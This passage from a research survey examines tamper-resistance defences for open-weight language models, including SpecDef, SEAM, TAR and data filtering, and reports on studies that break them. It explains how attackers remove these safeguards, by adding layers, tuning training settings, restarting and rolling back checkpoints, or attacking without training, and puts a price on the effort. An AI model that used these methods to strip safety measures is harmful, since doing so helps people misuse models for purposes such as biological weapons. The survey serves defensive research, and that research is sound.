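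High curvature forces the attacker to use a low learning rate, but learning rates have a practical minimum. Rosati and colleagues report that many language models learn nothing at rates below about 0.000001 because the updates are too small to have any effect. If the curvature requires a rate below that minimum, any rate high enough for the model to learn will make training diverge.

### How SpecDef steepens the landscape

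The method they derive, Spectral Deformation or SpecDef, works on singular values. A weight matrix stretches its input by different factors in different directions, and the singular values are those factors. Rosati and colleagues prove that the largest curvature of a network is at least

s × σ × t × cos θ₁ × cos θ₂

where σ is the largest singular value of one weight matrix, s and t are singular values of the quantities that multiply it when one works out the curvature, and the cosines measure how well the directions line up. If none of the other factors is close to zero, raising σ far enough raises the curvature as far as the developer likes.

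SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few layers by a chosen number, then inserts a layer after each one that shrinks the same directions by the same factor. Suppose a layer stretches one direction by 3, more than any other. With a multiplier of 1,000, it stretches that direction by 3,000, and the inserted layer multiplies the result by 0.001, so the output is the same as before. But if training raises the 0.001 to 0.002, the signal in that direction doubles.

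The developer runs the procedure once, with no training. It takes less than 15 seconds for ten layers of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters. Rosati and colleagues normally raise the top 25 singular values in each chosen matrix, because raising only one might leave the curvature low if it is badly aligned with the rest of the network.

In the main test, they took a copy of Llama 3.1 8B from which another method had removed knowledge of biological weapons, and tried to teach the knowledge back. They altered five randomly chosen layers and repeated each attack three times. An attack ended when the model answered more than 60% of test questions correctly or when its perplexity on ordinary text doubled, which they count as divergence. (Perplexity doubles when the average loss rises by 0.69, or roughly when the model gives the right word half the probability it used to.)

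| Learning rate | Accuracy without SpecDef | Multiplier 1,000 | Multiplier 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 61.6% | 42.4%, some runs diverged | 20.4%, all diverged |
| 0.000005 | 64.4% | 27.8%, all diverged | 22.4%, all diverged |
| 0.000008 | 63.7% | 26.7%, all diverged | 21.6%, all diverged |
| 0.00001 | 65.8% | 24.3%, all diverged | 21.7%, all diverged |
| 0.00003 | 65.1% | 21.8%, all diverged | 19.0%, all diverged |

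Without SpecDef, the attacks took an average of 26 to 120 steps to succeed. With a multiplier of 10,000, every run diverged, after an average of 10 to 13 steps. The runs stopped when perplexity doubled, which is a low threshold for calling a model ruined, and whether longer training would have repaired the model was not tested. The model had scored 20.4% before the attacks, so with the higher multiplier it had relearned almost nothing when they stopped.

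The multiplier a developer needs varies with the task. When Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmful questions and answers instead, a multiplier of 10,000 made only some of the runs diverge, while a million stopped all of them at every learning rate. In gpt-oss-20b, a multiplier of 1,000 was too weak against an attacker who trained small added matrices, but 10,000 was enough.

The method hardly affects the model's performance, as expected, since it doesn't change its outputs. Even with a multiplier of a billion, scores on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning moved by at most one percentage point.

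A multiplier that is too small can help the attacker. Steeper landscapes have larger gradients, so training may go faster as long as it doesn't diverge. Rosati and colleagues also protected Stable Diffusion, an image generator, from relearning to imitate Van Gogh. With a multiplier of 10,000, the defence worked at the standard learning rate of 0.0001. At a hundredth of that rate, the protected model recovered the style about as well as an unprotected one did in the standard attack. With a multiplier of a billion, the output was black at every rate they tried.

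### Optimisers that measure curvature

Some optimisers estimate the curvature and take smaller steps in steep directions, so they are an obvious thing to try against SpecDef. Rosati and colleagues tested three optimisers that adapt to the landscape's shape in different ways. Sophia failed at every learning rate they tried once the multiplier reached 1,000, and AdaHessian did the same at 10,000. Muon did better and still reached 62% accuracy at 1,000, but all its runs diverged at 100,000.

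To find out why, they trained a network to separate points on two intertwined spirals, keeping it small enough to calculate its whole Hessian. SpecDef put most of the extreme curvature into the interactions between different weights. Practical optimisers mostly ignore these interactions because a large model has too many pairs of weights to track. With KFAC, an older method that captures some of them, accuracy fell from 83.5% to 61.6%.

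Newton's method, which calculates the curvature exactly, doesn't necessarily help either. Its speed depends on how quickly the curvature changes as the weights move, and SpecDef tends to increase that rate too. The spiral test is weak evidence on this point, since Newton's method reached only 62.5% without SpecDef and 62.1% with it.

### Harmless training fails too

SpecDef steepens the landscape for every task, so it blocks both harmless and harmful fine-tuning. This is a serious drawback for most open-weight models. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge it and suggest that future methods might tie the raised singular values to particular kinds of data.

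They also say that SpecDef isn't secure. Its raised singular values are orders of magnitude larger than ordinary ones, with no attempt made to hide them, and an attacker who recognises the inserted layers can neutralise them. A cleverer way of raising the curvature might not leave such an obvious sign, so they ask whether any method of this kind could withstand an informed attacker.

### The limit theorem

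Rosati and colleagues prove that, under assumptions that most networks roughly satisfy, an attacker can reduce M, the largest singular value across a network's weight matrices, without changing what the network computes. Adding at most k − 1 layers for each original layer reduces M to its k-th root. If M is a million, k = 2 brings it down to 1,000, k = 3 to 100 and k = 6 to 10.

The defender gains little by choosing a larger M. If training works once the largest singular value is down to 100, raising M from a million to a trillion only increases the k that the attacker needs from 3 to 6. The bound also covers treating every layer, so the attacker doesn't need to find out which ones the developer changed. With guards, by contrast, missing even one can make the attack fail.

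A second theorem makes the result general. It covers networks that alternate weight matrices with simple activation functions, and it assumes that:

- the activation functions don't amplify their inputs much, and their slopes don't change sharply
- the inputs have a limited size.

Under these conditions, the data and the activation functions can each contribute only a bounded amount to the curvature, so any method that raises it without limit must work through the weight matrices, where the first theorem applies. Rosati and colleagues argue that attention layers and normalisation satisfy similar bounds, and that an exception would need a "very exotic architecture".

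The first theorem bounds the singular values and doesn't itself promise that training will succeed afterwards. For that they ran experiments. The first used the Llama model again, with SpecDef on one layer and a learning rate of 0.00003. This table gives the accuracy the attacker reached, with the corresponding root of the multiplier in brackets:

| Layers added | Multiplier 100,000 | Multiplier 1 million | Multiplier 1 billion |
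|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 15% | 18% |
| 1 | 62% (316) | 21% (1,000) | 17% (31,623) |
| 2 | 61% (46) | 60% (100) | 17% (1,000) |
| 3 | 61% (18) | 61% (32) | 61% (178) |

The attack failed whenever the root was 1,000 or more and succeeded whenever it was 316 or less. That fits the theorem very well, although the table covers only one model and one learning rate.

### What the attack costs

Undoing SpecDef on one layer takes few resources, so Rosati and colleagues also tested a model in which they had altered every layer. They used SmolLM2, a small language model with 360 million parameters, whose ordinary safeguards disappear within ten steps of harmful fine-tuning. The layers that SpecDef inserts enlarged it to 876 million parameters. To undo the defense, the attacker needed about 4 times as many parameters as this enlarged model for a multiplier of 100,000, 6 times for a million and 10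 times for ten million.

Compared with the original 360 million, these are increases of roughly 10, 15 and 24 times. In one case the attacked model had 4.99 billion parameters, its memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 GB, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. (The paper's wording attaches these figures to the multiplier of ten million, but 4.99 billion is 5.7 times 876 million, so they probably belong to one million.)

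If the same ratios held for an 8-billion-parameter model with a multiplier of a million, the attacker would have to fine-tune a model with well over 100 billion parameters. Someone with one graphics card couldn't do that, but it would still take far less compute than training an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch, since fine-tuning takes so few steps.

A general attack takes this much effort, but SpecDef itself may take less to undo because it has recognisable layers. Rosati and colleagues think that a general attack requiring much less effort than theirs is unlikely. When they tried simple attacks, such as rounding the weights to a coarser number format, the model stopped working.

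### Does the theorem cover SEAM?

Rosati and colleagues' proof is about raised curvature, so it may not cover SEAM, which works by making the harmful and benign gradients oppose each other. They write more broadly that their attack applies to any open-weight defence that maximises training time for unsafe purposes. Read loosely, that includes SEAM, because an attacker never gets a model that is both harmful and useful, however long they fine-tune.

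Lowering the curvature doesn't by itself stop the gradients for harmful and ordinary tasks from opposing each other. If an attacker rescales every weight by the same factor, both gradients change length but keep their directions. Harmful training then still raises the loss on ordinary tasks, though more smoothly.

Rescaling the weights unevenly does change the angle between the gradients, but this doesn't always help the attacker. In the earlier example, the harmful gradient was (1, 0) and the benign gradient was (−0.8, 0.6), with a cosine of −0.8. Suppose the attacker replaces the second weight with 10 times a new weight that is a tenth as large. The benign gradient becomes (−0.8, 6) and the cosine changes to about −0.13. The attacker gains nothing from this, because a harmful step of 0.1 still changes only the first weight and still raises the benign loss by 0.08.

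To escape the damage, the attacker would need a rewriting that mixes the weights so that a step on the harmful task also helps protect the model's general abilities. Finding one requires information about the gradients of both the harmful and benign losses. If these gradients are exactly opposite, no rewriting of the same weights can help, because every small change that lowers the harmful loss raises the benign one. SEAM's security against this kind of stripping therefore depends on how close the gradients are to exactly opposite, and on how far from the released weights this opposition extends.

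Rosati and colleagues didn't test SEAM, partly because they had no public model to test. Their comparison with earlier defences, including TAR, found no sign that those defences raise the curvature the way SpecDef does, and they write that their framework "does not rule out these resistance methods as a class". This is hard to reconcile with the broader claim in the body of the paper. It seems right to read the theorem more narrowly, as ruling out unlimited steepness as a source of security while leaving open whether anyone can remove a defence that depends on the directions of gradients.

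### Does the local shape survive training?

A defence based on directions may have a different weakness, because the directions change as the weights move. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) examine the related problem of why fine-tuning on harmless data, such as maths problems, often weakens a model's ordinary safety training.

Springer and colleagues argue that unrelated training could still move a model's weights in the directions its safety depends on, even if there are few of them. Suppose a model has seven billion weights and 1,000 such directions. A random step would have only about one seven-millionth of its squared length in those directions, so it would almost completely miss them. But training steps aren't random, they say, and the sensitive directions rotate as the weights change, so a map of them is accurate only in a "vanishingly small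 neighborhood" of the starting point.

Even if the first step avoids the sensitive directions, later ones may not. After a short training time t, the change in the weights is approximately

−tg + ½t²Hg

where g is the gradient at the start and H is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. The first term is the direction in which training sets off. The second describes how the path bends, and it can point into a sensitive direction when the first doesn't.

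Suppose the fine-tuning loss is −x − 0.1xy and the safety loss is 50y². At x = 0 and y = 0, the gradient of the fine-tuning loss is (−1, 0), so training at first changes only x. But as x grows, so does the size of the gradient in y. At time t = 1, y is about 0.05 and the safety loss is about 0.125. At t = 2, y is about 0.2 and the safety loss is about 2, which is 16 times as large.

Springer and colleagues prove that damage to safety grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time if three conditions hold. Safety must depend on a few steep directions, the initial gradient must almost entirely avoid them, and the training path must bend towards them. The result holds early in training and assumes infinitely small steps. They also show that rotation of the steep directions changes the bounds only slightly in this early period, so the growth comes from the bending of the path.

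Their experiments support parts of this account. In two small models, they found safety depended on relatively few steep directions. When they trained all the weights, a measure of how far training moved the weights in those directions mostly separated harmless datasets from ones that damaged safety. The measure didn't clearly separate them when they trained small added matrices instead. They didn't directly measure the fourth-power growth.

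*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning leaves the model's internal representation of safety in place but concentrates new steepness in the later layers, disrupting the step that turns the representation into a refusal. The paper also finds that safety training makes the relevant landscape flatter, whereas Springer and colleagues describe it as sharp. The two may be measuring different things, but there is no agreement yet on what the landscape around a safe model looks like.

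Neither paper studies self-destructing models, so they apply to SEAM only indirectly. A curved path might carry an attacker out of the region where the gradients oppose each other, or further into it. SEAM's collapse after 50,000 very small steps suggests that the trap extends a long way in the attacker's direction, but it may not extend as far in others. If a hospital fine-tuned a SEAM model on its own records and someone then attacked the result, the attack would start from weights where nobody had set the angle between the gradients. Springer and colleagues' argument is a good reason to test that case.

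### Safety without adversaries, security against them

Whether needing 4 or 10 times the parameters matters depends on who is doing the training. Rosati and colleagues distinguish a safety regime, in which nobody is trying to defeat the defence, from a security regime with motivated attackers of varying skill and budget.

In the safety regime, they think raising the curvature is useful. It could stop someone from removing a model's safeguards by accident, or stop a training process from rewarding unsafe behaviour. Nobody in these cases would add layers to flatten the landscape, so the limit theorem hardly matters. But people who remove safeguards by accident are usually fine-tuning for some harmless purpose, and SpecDef would prevent that too. In its present form, SpecDef suits a model that its developer doesn't want anyone to train at all.

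In the security regime, the theorem implies that the defence can only make an attack harder. Rosati and colleagues expect this to deter attackers with little skill or money, but not a state that wants help with weapons. They leave out attackers who can afford to train a model from scratch or to distil one, which means training a new model on the protected model's answers. For stronger guarantees, they look to hardware that can prove what software it is running and to forms of encryption that let someone compute with a model without having free use of its weights.

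## Can an attacker reach the goal without setting off the defence?

A guard can run as its developer intended and still fail to protect the program. Wurster and colleagues showed this by modifying the operating system so that the checksum code reads an unaltered copy of the program while the processor executes an altered one. The checksums are therefore correct, and the attacker doesn't need to find or understand any of the guards.

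Attackers can get around a shaped loss landscape too, and they have more ways to do it. TAR, SEAM and CTRAP all prepare a model for particular kinds of training, but whoever downloads the weights can train them differently or not at all. Researchers have tried attacks ranging from changing the order of training examples to using no training.

### The same attacks, run again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, began with about the smallest change possible. They took two defended models that the developers had released, along with the developers' own attack code, and repeated the original tests with the training examples in random order. One model used TAR. The other used RepNoise, a 2024 defence that trains a model's activations on harmful text to resemble random noise. (Peter Henderson, who co-wrote the first paper on self-destructing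 models, is one of Qi's co-authors.)

Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times. The TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that a third brought the model's score on biosecurity questions to about 45%. Those figures fell within the range of the new results, but for all three attacks the most successful run passed 60%, close to the undefended model's score. Against RepNoise, too, the most successful run at two of the three learning rates left the model almost as harmful as one with no defence.

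An attacker who fails can start again from a fresh copy of the weights. If one run in five succeeds, ten runs give an 89% chance of at least one success. The resistance claimed for TAR has also fallen, from attacks of up to 5,000 steps in the version that Qi and colleagues examined to "hundreds of steps" in the published abstract by Tamirisa and colleagues.

Qi and colleagues then varied the training software and a few settings, and the attacks on TAR became more reliable. In the attacks that TAR had resisted, the gradients were enormous during the first few steps, and they suspect that the resulting jumps in the weights damaged the model. With settings that made the start of training more stable, the loss fell smoothly and the model regained most of its biosecurity score every time. If their explanation is right, TAR makes training difficult only in a small region around the released weights,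 and an attacker who gets through that region carefully can then train the model fairly normally.

### Ten defences at five learning rates

Those tests covered only two defences. In 2026, Rosati and colleagues compared ten earlier defences with their own method, SpecDef. They used the same biology questions and five learning rates as in their main test of SpecDef, and stopped once a model passed 60% or had trained for about 500 steps. Nine of the ten defences modify a model that has already learned the material, and every one of those nine gave way at some learning rate. These were the average numbers of steps for two of them and for an undefended Llama 3.1 8B:

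| Learning rate | Undefended | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 93 | Not reached | Not reached |
| 0.000005 | 30 | 40 | 126 |
| 0.000008 | 20 | 30 | 76 |
| 0.00001 | 20 | 30 | 66 |
| 0.00003 | 10 | 33 | 66 |

TAR appears to resist the attack well at the lowest learning rate, where the model's score rose only from 29.0% to 30.7% after 510 steps. At ten times that rate, the attack succeeded after 66 steps, compared with 20 for the undefended model.

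TAR did slow the attacker, by a factor of three to seven at the four higher rates. The difference in starting scores might explain part of this, but probably not much. Although the undefended model began at 48.2% and had less to learn, a model defended by another method, ELM, started at 20.4% and needed only 23 steps at a rate of 0.00001. It is less clear how much of the delay came from TAR's simulated attacks. GradDiff, a simpler method for making a model forget a subject, lasted an average of 70 steps at the same rate, although its results varied more between runs.

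SEAM wasn't in this comparison, but Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, fine-tuned a SEAM version of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful data. Afterwards it gave harmful answers to 73.4% of the test requests, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model and 50.4% for a TAR model. The SEAM model had probably not collapsed, since a fully collapsed model would have written nonsense, as SEAM's did in its developers' tests. This is a poor result for SEAM, but Kuo and colleagues trained the defended models themselves, and SEAM's developers might have trained a stronger one.

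### TamperBench

A developer who tests a defence against only a few attacks can easily choose ones that happen to fail. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this by searching automatically for effective attack settings. It tested nine attacks on 21 models of 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, five of which had added defences. Seven of the attacks were deliberate, and the other two were ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, to represent users who weaken safeguards by accident.

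Hossain and colleagues searched 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, then picked the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. This condition matters for self-destructing models because it excludes attacks that ruin the model. When the search optimised for harmfulness alone, some models looked harmful but had lost most of their abilities. Qwen3 8B, for example, fell from 59% to 18% on the knowledge test.

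The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether an answer complies with the request and how specific and convincing it is. For every model, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74 and left general knowledge largely intact. The highest scores for the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were between 0.86 and 0.90. Plain fine-tuning on harmful data was nearly as effective as the best attack, averaging 0.82 across all 21 models compared with 0.84.

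One attack, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs and leaves the weights alone, had only a fairly mild effect on the larger models. TAR also resisted attack a little better than the other defences, with a worst score 0.12 below that of the same model without TAR. But the TAR model scored only about 18% on the knowledge test before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About eight percentage points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. An attacker who breaks TAR therefore gets a harmful model that is also much less capable than the original.

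In a separate experiment, Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to three models each, giving a different set of 21 models. One defence was SDD, which is based on irrelevant answers. On two of the three models with SDD, the average harmfulness after deliberate attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended model's. Since these results count only attacks that left general knowledge mostly intact, the search must have found settings that avoided SDD's collapse.

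Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' general knowledge scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, but average harmfulness after deliberate attacks was still at least 0.70.

Hossain and colleagues used the settings that each defence's original paper recommended, so better-tuned versions might do better. They also didn't test SEAM or CTRAP. In preliminary tests on bigger models without added defences, one attack raised Llama 3 70B to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version, so there is no sign that size alone protects a model.

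### No training at all

Kuo and colleagues also tried two low-effort attacks that involve no training, and the more effective one had success rates of 16% to 96% against their SEAM and TAR models. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports large increases in harmful answers, again without training, from a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard. The paper argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves often have easier ways to misuse it.

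SEAM's opposing gradients and the simulated attacks in TAR and CTRAP are meant to hinder someone who trains the model, so any protection they give against attacks that involve no training is a side effect.

### The ability is still in the weights

All these failures probably have the same cause. The models had learned the harmful material, or how to answer harmful questions, before the developer applied the defence. The defence blocks some of the ways an attacker can recover that ability, but leaves much of the ability in place.

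Qi and colleagues propose a simple test of whether a developer has really removed some knowledge from a model. If so, training on unrelated data can't bring it back, because the data don't contain it. They fine-tuned the TAR model on harmless biology text, which TAR's developers had used to preserve the model's general abilities, and it regained most of its score on hazardous questions. RepNoise failed a similar test. After fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples, the model answered many of the harmful questions it had refused.

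The defence in the first released version of the TAR biosecurity model failed even without fine-tuning. The model scored about 25% on the standard multiple-choice test, the same as guessing. When Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in a chat format and read its full answers, it got more than 45% right. Its test score was low partly because it didn't give a letter where the test expected one. A second version fixed this but was also less likely to answer ordinary biology questions.

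A developer also has to anticipate a very large number of paths. TAR's training for biosecurity covered six. An attacker who considers five learning rates, four optimisers, three learning-rate schedules and two ways of choosing which weights to train has 120 combinations, before choosing any data.

Rosati and colleagues considered defences that make gradients too noisy for an attacker to use, but rejected the idea because Athalye and colleagues (2018) had shown that attackers can easily defeat such defences. The low-loss region still exists when the gradient leading to it is hidden. Suppose the loss falls from 5 to 1 in a series of flat steps. The gradient on each step is zero, so ordinary training makes no progress, but an attacker can still find the direction of lower loss by comparing points on different steps.

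TAR and SEAM don't flatten gradients like this, and SEAM's opposing gradients do obstruct anyone who follows them. The comparison still seems apt because the developer has changed the directions available near the released weights but hasn't put the attacker's goal out of reach.

### Models that never learned the material

A developer could avoid the problem by never teaching the model the dangerous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered text. They flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list they had compiled on biological threats. Their strictest filter removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the main training set. A milder version used a small classifier to keep some flagged documents that looked harmless. The classifier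 used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

The filtered models scored about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge and reasoning. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on scientific text about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million words and word fragments. By their measure, the models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as the best existing defences that modify a finished model. (They didn't include TAR in the comparison, because they considered it expensive and delicate.)

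The filtered models also passed the kind of test that TAR and RepNoise had failed. Fine-tuning them on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't raise their scores on biological threats. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful text. We would expect these results if the filtered models lacked the knowledge and the others had only learned not to use it.

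The 10,000-step result comes from four training runs at a single learning rate, 0.00002. In Rosati and colleagues' comparison, a filtered model reached only 47.6% after 510 steps at a rate of 0.00001, but at 0.00003 it passed 60% after an average of 126 steps. No other earlier defence lasted as long at 0.00003, though this is still far fewer than 10,000 steps.

The two tests aren't directly comparable. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard biosecurity questions, so they removed questions that other language models could answer from the options alone. The filtered model scored 40.8% in Rosati and colleagues' test before any attack, which suggests such shortcuts helped it there. Some of the later improvement may have come from getting better at multiple-choice tests, but it isn't clear how much.

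Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document may not need much help from the model, although that argument is weaker if the document is hard to understand.

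Filtering also has a more basic limitation, which is that it seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. A model can't easily work out the details of an unfamiliar laboratory technique, but it doesn't need special knowledge to insult someone or agree to a harmful request. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data with toxic text filtered out didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise found that a model with safety measures built into its initial training was vulnerable to attacks that involved no further training. SEAM and CTRAP are mainly meant to stop a model from complying with harmful requests, so filtering can't simply replace them.

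Filtering also has practical drawbacks. A developer has to do it before the main training, which rules it out for existing models. O'Brien and colleagues tested it on only one subject and on fairly weak models, which they trained on far less text than most models of that size. A filtered model also lacks dangerous knowledge that could be useful to doctors and researchers.

### The case for imperfect defences

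Tamirisa and colleagues concluded from their work on TAR that progress on tamper resistance is "tractable". One way to make progress is to train against more attacks, as they did when they added attacks in two stages. Hossain and colleagues tested a related idea by tuning the settings of two defences against a weakened attack, with 2% harmful data and at most 64 steps.

The tuning helped against that attack. Harmfulness fell from 0.56 to 0.07 with a defence called Booster on Qwen3 8B, and from 0.39 to 0.22 with a version of TAR on a Llama 3 model. When Hossain and colleagues returned to the full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every version, tuned or untuned. These defences may therefore be useful to a company that fine-tunes models for customers and can limit the amount of training and screen the data, but the maker of an open-weight model can't do either.

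Kuo and colleagues added training against the more effective of their two attacks that need no fine-tuning. On a small Gemma model, this reduced the attack's success rate from 80% to 64% with SEAM and from 76% to 55% with TAR. Both rates are still far above zero, the rate at which the same models gave harmful answers before any attack. Oddly, the added training worked best without SEAM or TAR, reducing the success rate from 93% to 49%, although the model then refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

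The added training didn't make the undefended Llama 3.1 8B more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. Combined with TAR, it produced the best overall result in that experiment, with success rates of 43% for fine-tuning and 67% for the other attack. This supports combining defences, but both rates are far too high for a model with dangerous abilities.

TAR may be partly resistant even without this addition. In Kuo and colleagues' main test of attacks without training, the attacks succeeded on 26%, 62% and 33% of requests in three harmful sets for TAR, compared with 73%, 96% and 93% for SEAM. The 33% is less impressive than it looks, because the TAR model already gave harmful answers to 29% of those requests before the attack. TAR also scored lower on general knowledge, with 47.4% against 63.0% for SEAM and 68.0% for the undefended model. In a second experiment with the same base model, the attack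 success rate against TAR was 83%, so its resistance seems to depend heavily on how the developer trains it.

Defenders can also argue that they don't need to stop everyone. Qi and colleagues accept that TAR and RepNoise may make some attacks harder, and suggest that developers make narrower claims, as the makers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A similar rating for a model might specify the training methods, number of steps and range of learning rates that it can withstand. This would be more informative than calling the model tamper-resistant, though an attacker would have no reason to stay within those limits.

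O'Brien and colleagues doubt that a modest number of extra steps will deter anyone, because someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run several thousand. They think good data may be a bigger obstacle, at least for a filtered model, because the attacker has to supply knowledge that the model never had. The research dataset they used contains only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, but it and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce.

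An unskilled attacker might also get an altered model without breaking the defence. If one skilled person breaks it and publishes the new weights, everyone else can download them, just as people download cracked programs. The defence may then do little to stop would-be attackers from using an altered model, even if it stops 99% of them from making one themselves.

The argument for imperfect defences is stronger when nobody is trying to break them. After deliberate attacks, the average harmfulness of a Llama 3 model was 0.85 with or without CRL, one of the defences in TamperBench. After ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, the average was 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without.

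## What does a failed attempt cost the attacker, and what does it reveal?

Few attackers break a guarded program or a defended model on the first try, so the protection a defence gives depends on how many resources each failed attempt uses up and how much the attacker learns from it.

### The price of another try

When a guard crashes a program, the attacker restarts it. If an edit has spoiled the file, they copy the original again, which takes seconds. Some of the responses that Falcarin and colleagues list could do the attacker more harm, such as destroying files or alerting the vendor. An attacker who expects this can run the program in a virtual machine with no network connection and restore the machine to a saved state afterwards.

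A collapsed model also leaves the original download untouched. The attacker loses the computation that went into one fine-tuning run, which is easy to estimate for the standard attack on SEAM. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 harmful examples in batches of four, so 250 steps went through the data once. Suppose each example has 200 word fragments. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each fragment, so with seven billion weights the run needs

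6 × 7 billion × 200,000 = 8.4 × 10¹⁵ operations

The training would take 42 seconds at 200 trillion operations a second, a cautious figure for the Nvidia H100 cards that Wang and colleagues used. Loading the model and testing the result probably take longer than that. If the whole attempt takes ten minutes on a card that rents for $3 an hour, it costs 50 cents.

If a fraction p of attempts succeed, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average. At 50 cents each, a defence that holds 99% of the time costs the attacker about $50. To cost them $10,000, it would have to hold 99.995% of the time. (This assumes that the attacker learns nothing between attempts, which favours the defender. It also assumes that some attempts do succeed, and no number of restarts helps against a defence with no gap in it.)

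Henderson and colleagues allowed for restarts by judging each attacker on the best of 50 fine-tuning trials. Fifty runs of 250 steps come to 12,500 steps, a quarter as many as in the longest single attack in SEAM's tests. Casper and colleagues point out that even an attack of several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They consider it unclear whether developers can build in enough resistance to meaningfully hinder misuse.

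Software makers can slow an attacker down by delaying the failure that tampering causes. *Delayed and Controlled Failures in Tamper-Resistant Software* (Tan, Chen and Jakubowski, 2006) compares this delay to the pause a login system imposes between password guesses. If the program fails a day after each edit, 50 trials in a row take 50 days, compared with less than an hour if it fails after a minute. The attacker can test many altered copies at once, but only if the edits don't depend on the results of earlier ones.

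A shaped loss landscape can make a training run longer, as SpecDef does by forcing small steps, but it can't keep the attacker from seeing the result, because the attacker's own code does the training and can test the model after any step.

### What a crash gives away

Tan and colleagues illustrate a bad response with a program that divides 1 by 0 when it detects tampering. A debugger shows that the processor stopped at the division, and the check is right beside it, so the attacker doesn't have to search for it. They say many successful attacks on commercial protection began with a naive response like this. The patent on Chang and Atallah's technique, *Guards for application in software tamperproofing*, criticises earlier products on the same grounds. Its own guards can change an instruction or data that the program won't use until later, so the first symptom may be a wrong calculation somewhere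 else.

Tan and colleagues automate this kind of delay with pointers, which are variables that hold memory addresses. When the program detects tampering, it overwrites a pointer with an invalid address. The program crashes only when another function uses the pointer, and the crash looks like an ordinary programming error.

The difficulty is choosing where to overwrite the pointer. A debugger also shows the call stack, which lists the functions that have started but not finished, and the function that overwrites the pointer shouldn't be on it. Suppose that the function "main" calls f, and that f calls g and then uses the pointer. When the program crashes in f, both f and "main" are still on the call stack. But g has finished, so the tool can overwrite the pointer there. If a program has too few suitable pointers, the tool creates more by making the program access its ordinary global variables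 through pointers, which slows it down somewhat.

This scheme is weaker against an attacker who can easily restart the program. They can learn from the crash which pointer was corrupted, then run the program again with the debugger set to stop whenever anything writes to that pointer. Tan and colleagues also recommend separating the check from the response. The check sets a hidden flag that the response reads later, so finding one doesn't immediately expose the other. They concede that attackers can still often find the check in practice, by reading the code or tracing back from the response.

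### A program that keeps running

An attacker who has removed some guards and sees no failure can't conclude that none are left. The patent describes extra code that changes the program's path so that some guards are skipped in a given run. Suppose the attacker has missed one guard, which runs in one run out of ten. The chance of 20 clean runs is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and it falls below 1% only at 44 runs. But the attacker doesn't know the rate, so they don't know how many clean runs are enough.

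A guard that runs less often may be worse for the attacker. If it runs in one launch out of a thousand, the attacker could test for weeks without encountering it. But once 10,000 people each start the cracked program once a day, about ten a day will encounter it.

### What a fine-tuning run shows

An attacker who fine-tunes a model sees the loss at every step, can stop at any point to test how harmful and how capable the model is, and can save copies. At two bytes per weight, a copy of a seven-billion-weight model takes up 14 GB. If the model's general ability drops between steps 100 and 120, the attacker can go back to the copy from step 100 and continue at a lower learning rate, losing only 20 steps.

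This makes the middle of a run more important than published tests tend to suggest. In Wang and colleagues' slowest attack on SEAM, the model still had much of its general ability after 12,500 steps but had collapsed by 50,000. An attacker would want the best copy from between those two points. There may be no useful copy in that range, but two measurements aren't enough to tell.

A collapse may help the attacker see which training settings to change, but there is no guard in the model to find and remove. The enormous gradients in the failed attacks on TAR, for example, suggest starting the training more gently, which worked for Qi and colleagues.

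The failures that SEAM and CTRAP cause are easy to notice, as when a model writes "error" hundreds of times. A model could instead keep writing fluently but get the dangerous details wrong. Attackers might not notice, because someone who needs a model's help with a laboratory procedure may be unable to check its instructions, and a good score on multiple-choice questions doesn't prove that the instructions would work.

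Casper and colleagues discuss proposals to teach models false beliefs about hazardous procedures, which could have this effect without an attack to trigger it. So far these methods don't generalise reliably, and changing one belief can disturb others. The false beliefs would presumably mislead honest researchers too.

### One attack, many copies

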